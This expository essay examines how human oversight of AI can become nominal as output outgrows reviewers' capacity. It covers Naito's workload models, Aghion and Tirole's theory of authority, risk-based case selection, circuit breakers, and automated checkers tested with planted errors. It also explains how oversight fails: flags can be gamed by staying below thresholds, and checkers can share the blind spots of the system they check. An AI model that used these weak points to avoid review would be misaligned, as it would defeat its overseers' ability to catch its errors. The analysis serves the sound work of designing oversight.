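Naito's larger claim, in *The Supervision Paradox*, is that human oversight becomes a formality when the volume of AI output far exceeds human attention. The paper assumes that people remain legally liable for an AI system's errors, that human attention has a biological limit, and that economic pressure will push AI output far beyond that limit. It presents the argument as conditional, and much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. If output grows without limit and attention doesn't, output will eventually exceed what people can attend to, but that doesn't establish that their review stops changing outcomes.

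A later paper, Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes the argument more precise. If V is the number of cases, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time, then proper review of everything requires

V × L ≤ C

The reviewer with 1,200 cases needs 4,800 minutes (V × L) and has 480 (C), enough for a tenth of the work. Naito then proves that a workload growing by a constant percentage each year will eventually exceed a capacity growing by only a constant amount, however much spare capacity there was at first.

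Suppose an office starts with twice the reviewers it needs, and its workload grows by 30% a year. The table shows when the office will no longer have enough reviewers.

| What the office does | Years until work exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 |
| Hires 10% of its original staff every year | 3.9 |
| Doubles its staff at the start | 5.3 |
| Halves the growth of its workload to 15% | 5.0 |

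Doubling the staff gives the office another 2.6 years. Each later doubling would add the same amount of time but cost twice as much as the one before, so hiring alone will not solve the problem. Slowing the growth of the work does not require this repeated expense.

But the proof depends on growth rates that Naito assumes. The paper offers some evidence that AI increases the flow of work. Researchers who adopted language models posted between about 24% and 89% more preprints. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI. These increases don't show that the workload will keep growing by a constant percentage for years. Naito points out that if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the workload, an office that starts with enough reviewers never runs out. So much depends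 on whether better tools can keep multiplying the work one reviewer can do. Naito thinks they raise it only by a limited factor.

The paper also assumes that too much work makes review nominal. Naito takes the conditions for this as premises from earlier work and calls V × L ≤ C an uncalibrated hypothesis. The strongest evidence in the paper is a study of patent examiners. When a promotion reduces the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This shows that time pressure makes review worse, but not that it makes review useless, because a hurried examiner may still refuse many bad applications.

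The same doubt applies to the software company whose pull requests tripled, because nobody measured how many faults its reviewers caught before or after the increase. An experiment could answer the question for one kind of work by giving similar reviewers 60, 120, 300 or 1,200 cases a day, with the same share of planted errors. Review has become nominal when the workload is so high that reviewers reject wrong proposals no more often than right ones.

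Naito limits the argument to fields where mistakes are serious, no mechanical check exists, people or organisations answer for the errors, and anybody can submit more work. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit this description. A hospital with a fixed staff doesn't, because the number of scans depends on the number of patients. Allegheny's hotline probably doesn't either, because a faster risk model doesn't lead to more reports of child abuse. In places like these, a faster machine might even give people more time for each case, if their managers let them keep it.

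Systems of interacting AI agents are closer to Naito's description, because agents can create work for each other without any new customers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. The report is a framework for choosing controls, so a failure's inclusion doesn't show how common it is.

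### Why a boss may choose to know less

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a boss can keep the right to decide but lose control of most decisions. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information.

In the simplest form of their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his recommendation because she expects to gain from it. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. If neither succeeds, they do nothing, since a project picked blindly could be a disaster.

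Suppose e is 0.8. The table shows how 100 decisions turn out on average when the boss is usually informed and when she rarely is.

| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boss decides from her own information | 60 | 10 |
| Subordinate effectively decides | 32 | 72 |
| Neither knows enough, so nothing happens | 8 | 18 |

The boss signs every project in both columns, and her formal authority is the same, but the subordinate's share of the real decisions rises from 32% to 72%. Wiener noticed something similar in ancient slavery. He thought a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him.

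The boss may have good reasons to accept this. Suppose a project she chooses is worth 100 to her, and one the subordinate chooses is worth 90, because they want slightly different things. When she is usually informed, she decides 60% of cases herself, and her average gain is 0.6 × 100 + 0.32 × 90 = 88.8. When she usually isn't, it is 0.1 × 100 + 0.72 × 90 = 74.8. If the time she needs to stay informed is worth more to her than the difference of 14, she is better off knowing less. If the subordinate's choices were worth only 50 to her, the difference would be 30, and she would have a stronger reason to do her own research.

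When the boss knows less, the subordinate can also work harder, because he has less reason to fear that she will overrule him. If e rises to 0.95, her average gain recovers to about 87. Aghion and Tirole conclude that giving subordinates more real authority promotes initiative but reduces the boss's control. They also say that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority, and a supervisor with too many cases or too little time to react faces these same problems.

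The comparison with a machine fails in several ways, most seriously when the subordinate knows nothing. In the model he then recommends nothing, so no harm follows. A risk score or a coding agent normally produces an answer anyway, and a wrong answer often looks much like a right one. If the machine's proposal is wrong whenever the subordinate would have been uninformed, and an uninformed boss approves everything, the last row of the table becomes 8 bad decisions per 100 in the first column and 18 in the second.

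Overruling a program also doesn't discourage it, so a supervisor can't expect to get more initiative from it by paying less attention. Unlike a subordinate, a program has no reputation or job to lose if it gives bad advice, and the people who use it carry the liability. The boss in the model knows when she is uninformed, but a supervisor with automation bias may believe she has checked a proposal that she has only accepted.

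### Approving rules or choosing cases

Wiener accepted that people would sometimes use machines they could not interrupt. In that case, he wrote, they had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. A supervisor who approves rules instead of individual cases follows this advice. This approach also fits Samuel's view, because the programmer's intentions then govern every case the machine handles. The supervisor keeps control of the policy, but one mistake in a rule affects everybody it covers.

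A supervisor who approves rules instead of individual cases may also approve the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a learning machine that trained for nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine could win under those rules while destroying the country. A general could study the rules for a week and still not think of what was missing. Approving rules therefore helps a supervisor who has too many cases to review, but it requires even more understanding than reviewing the cases does.

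Choosing cases by risk keeps a person reviewing some individual decisions, as in the tiered approval of coding agents. Suppose software flags 100 of the 1,200 daily cases, and those 100 contain 80% of the 24 errors. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each case and catches 75% of the errors in them will stop about 14 errors a day, compared with 1.8 if she reviewed 120 cases chosen at random.

She now depends on the software that picks the cases, though, and someone who submits false claims can learn what triggers a flag and stay just below it. The other 4.8 errors a day go unflagged and take effect without her review. That is about 1,200 errors in a year of 250 working days. She has time for another 20 cases a day, and if she picks them at random from the unflagged ones, she will catch about 16 of those errors over the year. These checks directly prevent very little harm, but they give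 her a rough idea of what the software misses and a reason to change how it flags cases.

### Slowing down and stopping

The natural remedy for slow human reactions is to delay a decision's effect, as the bank does when it holds payments for an hour. The delay gives a person time to prevent harm without slowing the machine's calculations. It doesn't work for decisions that cannot wait, such as a Patriot crew's decision to fire at an incoming missile.

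Delaying decisions does not help a reviewer who has too many cases. If 1,200 cases arrive every day and the organisation holds each one for a week, the reviewer still has only 480 minutes a day to read them. The organisation has to reduce the number that arrive or accept that most will go unread.

*The Supervision Paradox* proposes doing this with hard limits on daily caseloads and a ban on approving cases in batches. *Flow-by-Flow* adds a way to ration submissions without judging their content. An office would estimate the work in each submission from things it can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and citations, and cap the total it accepts for review. People who wanted to submit more than the cap allowed could wait. Reviewers would keep enough time to make real decisions, but a complicated invention would count as more work than a trivial one, even if the complicated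 one mattered far more. Naito acknowledges that well-resourced applicants could pay to get around the obstacle.

In Naito's simulation, work exceeds capacity a median of three years later under the scheme than it does if only supervision is improved. The simulation uses assumed ranges for the important quantities, so it shows what the scheme would achieve if those assumptions were right. In most runs the advantage disappears if the scheme's effect on workload fades within about six years. Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time.

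Stock exchanges stop all trading, including trading by machines, when prices fall too far. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically, after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading in all US stocks for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. A 13% fall does the same, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Nobody has to notice the fall or decide whether it is serious enough. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

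Even a very short halt can help. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, partly because of automated trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a person to study a market, so the people in control were those who had written the rule for the pause, before they could know what would happen that afternoon.

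Other markets kept trading during the pause, and some shares briefly changed hands for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades. They could do this because a trade, unlike a missile strike or a bowel operation, is a record that an exchange can reverse.

A limit can also cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early twice in its first week. Critics thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days.

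Automatic halts also miss harm that builds up slowly. A program that underpays every customer by 1% would never trigger a limit designed for sudden losses. Halts also need somebody with authority over all the machines involved. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can govern its own agents, but not the other organisations' agents they deal with. A stock exchange can stop everyone who trades on it, but a company that switches off its purchasing agent doesn't stop its suppliers' agents.

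Someone also has to decide what happens while the machine is off. Investors can tolerate a closed market for 15 minutes, but a patient on an automatic ventilator needs the ventilator to keep running.

### Letting machines check machines

A second machine can check 1,200 cases as easily as 120. Suppose it holds 90% of the wrong proposals for the reviewer, along with 1% of the right ones. She would receive about 33 cases a day and could read them all in a little over two hours. Only 2.4 of the 24 errors would never reach her. Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, suggests that such figures are possible for at least some kinds of work.

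But the figure of 2.4 errors a day holds only if the checker is equally good at catching every error. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding it shares with the original system, it will miss all 12 of those and 10% of the other 12, so more than 13 errors a day will get through. NELL's programs let through the mistakes they shared in much the same way.

Naito objects that somebody has to verify the checker, and that a person who approves its output without doing so certifies work that nobody has reviewed. This is a good objection to trusting an untested checker, but a less convincing argument that the problem never ends, because testing a checker doesn't require rereading its cases. A supervisor could plant 200 errors, and if the checker found 180, its true catch rate on errors of that kind would probably be between 85% and 94%. The test would take the same work whether the system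 handled 1,200 cases a day or 12,000.

The supervisor would then control which checker is used, what standard it has to meet and when to stop using it. She would have to repeat the test whenever either machine changed, and keep looking for kinds of error that she hadn't thought to plant. Naito's assumption about capacity matters most here, because an organisation's capacity to review can grow along with the workload if a tested machine counts towards it, but not if only a person's own reading counts.

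A checker that doesn't share the first machine's way of reasoning is even better. Bun's old tests could show that the new program behaved differently without any reasoning about why. Reid and colleagues regard software as something of an exception, because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, they note, verification takes a qualified practitioner's judgment, so a firm that used a second machine to verify work would still need a lawyer to decide which machine was right.
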